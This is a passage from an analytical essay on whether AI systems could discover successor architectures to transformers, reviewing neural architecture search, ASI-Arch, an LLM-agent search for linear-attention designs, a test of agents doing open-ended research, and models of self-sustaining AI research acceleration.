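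Ramsundar's forecast shows most clearly how much can depend on discoverability. He gives slightly better than even odds that 15 years of research at today's scale will produce AGI, which he says must have a body and make no mistakes that a 10-year-old would find silly. He thinks this requires robust common sense, intuitive physics, embodiment, long-term planning and continual learning. If the five were independent, each would need an 87 percent chance of success for AGI to have a 50 percent chance. Yet Ramsundar also sees a reasonable chance that researchers will still be struggling with continual learning after 15 years. If its chance of success is only 70 percent, the other four must average 92 percent, which is high for embodiment and decade-long planning.

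## Whether AI systems could find the architecture themselves

Estimates like Ramsundar's could be far too late if AI systems do much of the research. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher", and that nobody has to claim scaling will solve the problem automatically.

If he is right, scaling is a form of architecture search. A company that spent all its money on larger transformers would also be getting better AI researchers, so its preference for scaling would no longer count against the direction premise. The larger model would only have to be very good at one profession, AI research, which is a lower bar than AGI.

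Marblestone doesn't expect AI systems to find the architecture soon, because he thinks leaving the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs. Sarma and colleagues also report a stronger doubt, without endorsing it, that AI systems with current architectures may be unable to invent their successors at all. On this view, developing world models or neurosymbolic designs would require conceptual leaps that these systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make the breakthrough first.

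Doubt that AI systems could find the architecture is strongest if research requires abilities they lack. Someone who works on a problem for a year learns from each failed experiment, and a model may need to learn continually in the same way before it can invent a method for doing so. But a research team can divide the work, keep written records and leave the hardest judgments to people. A lot therefore depends on which parts of the work AI can do. Engineering gets an experiment to run, and tuning improves an existing design, for example by speeding up one of its calculations. Somebody also has to propose designs that work on a different principle, and AI systems could be excellent at engineering and tuning without ever doing that.

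### How a program searches for designs

Automated search is older than LLMs, and most versions follow the same steps:

1. Researchers define a space of possible designs. If each of 12 layers can use any of four kinds of memory, there are 4^12, or about 17 million, designs.
2. A program proposes some of them.
3. It trains a small version of each.
4. It scores the results, usually by their loss and a few tests.
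5. It keeps the best designs, varies them to make new proposals and returns to step 3.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published an influential version of this method, called neural architecture search, in 2017. They used reinforcement learning to train one network to write descriptions of other networks, rewarding it when those networks performed well.

Two years later, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested a much simpler method in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They picked designs at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. On a language test and an image test, this did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. A random search that shared weights between designs did better still.

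Random search can do this well if people have already chosen a good space to search, which is the hard part. If 5 percent of the designs in a space are excellent, 60 random picks have a 95 percent chance of including one, and a clever method can improve little on that. In a search for AGI, good designs are probably far rarer, and nobody knows what space to define.

LLMs can now help define the space of architectures to search. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an LLM designs a starting network and a space of variations around it, and a conventional program searches that space. Other systems have no fixed space and let the LLM write any code.

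### Faster code for existing designs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Dubach reports that it made one of the low-level programs used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. That program must take up only about a twentieth of the training time. Dubach also credits AlphaEvolve with recovering 0.7 percent of Google's total computing resources. That is worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but it does not change Gemini's design.

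The researcher Andrej Karpathy released a smaller system, autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, runs a five-minute experiment, checks the result and tries again. Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully, yet the agent found about 20 changes that together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 percent, or roughly half a percent each. This is good evidence that AI can tune an existing design, but it is little evidence about whether AI can replace that design with a new one.

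### ASI-Arch

The best-known attempt to have AI invent network designs is ASI-Arch. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, gave it the task of improving DeltaNet, a linear-attention network that uses the delta rule. One LLM agent proposed a design and wrote the code, another trained it and fixed errors, and a third analysed the result. For each new proposal, the system gave the first agent one of the ten best designs so far to modify, four others for comparison and relevant ideas from about 100 human papers. It ranked designs by

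score = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + J]

where σ is a function that keeps very large improvements from dominating the score. J is another LLM's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance.

The system tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. The researchers retested about 150 at 340 million parameters, called 105 of those state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. The best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points over 14 tests, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34.

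The first version of the paper called this an "AlphaGo moment" and claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs grew steadily with computing time. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post that the discussion site LessWrong rejected for its quality, still makes two fair criticisms. A straight line from one search shows only a local trend, and an LLM judge may reward a persuasive description over a good design.

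The paper's own results give stronger reasons for caution. The winning design gained 1.52 points on the eight tests used to guide the search, but only 0.25 on the six new ones. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, so chance may account for much of a difference this size. The five finalists also processed 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens a second in training than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. If the models had been trained for the same time instead of on the same amount of text, DeltaNet could have trained on much more text and might have caught up.

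One of ASI-Arch's safeguards would also make a breakthrough hard to find. A network can get a very low loss if a flaw in its design gives it access to the words it should predict, so the system discards any design whose training loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's. By the C4 constants, an eightfold saving in compute would lower the loss of a model this small by about 17 percent. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs was about that large in small tests, so ASI-Arch would probably have discarded a comparable advance as an error.

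The system's designs usually stayed close to existing work. Xu and colleagues had an LLM trace the ideas in each design, and the LLM attributed 52 percent to human papers, 38 percent to the system's earlier experiments and 10 percent to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original thinking was only 6.6 percent. Those designs mostly combined familiar parts. This fits Marblestone's doubt, although most human papers would probably look similar under the same analysis.

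### A 2026 search with a stronger model

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture results, with 1,773 rounds and 105 successful designs, match ASI-Arch's so closely that they appear to come from the same search. They therefore don't count as a replication.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, provide newer evidence. They ran 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with written guidance from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared 80 turns to propose and test an idea. After everyone had had one turn, the next went to the agent with the highest value of

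r + c√(ln N / n)

where r is the agent's average recent reward, n is the number of turns it has had, N is the total for all agents, and c sets how much the system favours exploration. Older turns count for less. If two agents have equal rewards but one has had nine turns and the other only one, the second gets three times the bonus for exploration.

The team trained 63 designs, each with 150 million parameters, using about 100 times as much compute per design as ASI-Arch had used in its first stage. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), builds on a recent human design called Gated DeltaNet-2. CFDN supplements the older network's memory grid with a single list of numbers that contributes the same background information to every lookup. When the two together predict a value wrongly, the network corrects the list first, then uses whatever error remains to update the grid.

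Several agents contributed to this design. One added the list, drawing on an earlier paper by human researchers, and another changed how the network scales its corrections. A version that corrected the grid first predicted text better but did worse at reasoning and retrieval, so another agent reversed the order.

The researchers then retrained CFDN with 1.3 billion parameters on 87 billion tokens, nearly six times as much text as ASI-Arch's finalists had. They gave each design the same total training compute, which makes the comparison fairer than ASI-Arch's. The first row below shows perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

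| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.9 | 33.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Finding facts hidden in artificial text | 25.8 | 29.8 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Finding facts in real documents | – | – | 32.5 | 33.4 |

CFDN kept its advantage in a larger model, but the advantage is small. The C4 constants are only a rough guide because they describe different text, but they suggest that CFDN lowers perplexity about as much as a fifth more compute would at both sizes. If so, CFDN saves a modest, constant share of compute and shows no sign of the steeper slope that made the transformer so valuable. Small tests can mislead, and the larger run used only about a 700,000th of the compute of the largest published run.

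What such a search finds depends heavily on the score it uses. On the quick retrieval test that guided the agents, CFDN scored 50.0 percent against 28.9 percent for the older network, a far larger lead than it had on the full test. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only text prediction, the search found a design that was better at predicting story endings but worse at reasoning and retrieval. A search for continual learning would need a score for learning over months, which nobody can measure in a short training run.

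Neither search tests Marblestone's doubt directly. Both stayed within linear attention, and Liu and colleagues also fixed the number of layers and the feed-forward network. Their agents proposed a new mechanism for an existing kind of network, which is more than tuning but much less than a new paradigm. A better test would resemble the one for Shannon's entropy, but use a model trained only on text from before the 2017 transformer paper. Researchers would ask it to improve on LSTMs and give it enough chips for its experiments. Attention already existed as an addition to LSTMs, so the model would have to work out that it could drop the LSTM and build a network around attention. If it did, Marblestone would have good reason to expect a successor sooner.

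### Research without a score

An agent that designs a linear-attention layer gets a score after every attempt, but much research has no such score to guide it because part of the work is deciding what to measure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas of LLMs and one about detecting when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs for each question. They couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' write-ups.

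The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main failure was poor judgment. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after weak tests on small datasets, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Giving up on ideas this quickly would be especially harmful in a search for new architectures, where a good idea may look bad at first.

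The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and raised many of the complaints that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats. If AI can recognize bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use such reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

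Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. A second attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, though stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much leading AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving results on known measures, the agents' weaknesses matter less for ordinary progress, but they still matter for finding a new paradigm.

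### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in a post, *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks of work, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

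Anthropic published an index of research automation the same month. According to the index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work Claude led. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but the figures would be much easier to trust if someone outside the company checked them.

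Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. A high share also doesn't show who had the ideas, because an agent can lead hundreds of experiments on training data without proposing a new network. The share of technical advances that AI produced would be more informative, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish it.

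### Whether the loop would sustain itself

Automated research could speed up AI progress for a while and then run into harder problems. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors ask in that paper when the process would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more compute. Better algorithms affect later research in two ways: they change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable of finding it. Progress accelerates by itself if

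a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of better algorithms on further algorithmic improvement each year, b is the effect of AI capability on that yearly improvement, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in the affected quantity when the other rises by 1 percent.

Suppose a is 0.5 and b × c is 0.2, for a total of 0.7. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, each year's improvement is 62 percent larger in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate is 19 percent lower. If b × c were 0.8, the total would be 1.3 and the growth rate would be 23 percent higher after the same doubling.

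Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been 9 percent per point. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 at the threshold. The 9 percent estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge this speedup. The effect also seems to be growing, so the paper doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

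But AI might accelerate only some kinds of research. The paper allows for AI that gets rapidly better at particular kinds of optimization while other improvements still depend on people. Such AI might make transformers cheaper every month without helping to find a different architecture.

Experiments need chips as well as ideas. Liu and colleagues let only one of their 16 agents propose at a time, partly because they didn't have enough computing power to test every agent's ideas. More agents would have meant more ideas waiting to be tested. AI systems with good enough judgment could choose better experiments and need fewer, but the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did worst at judgment.
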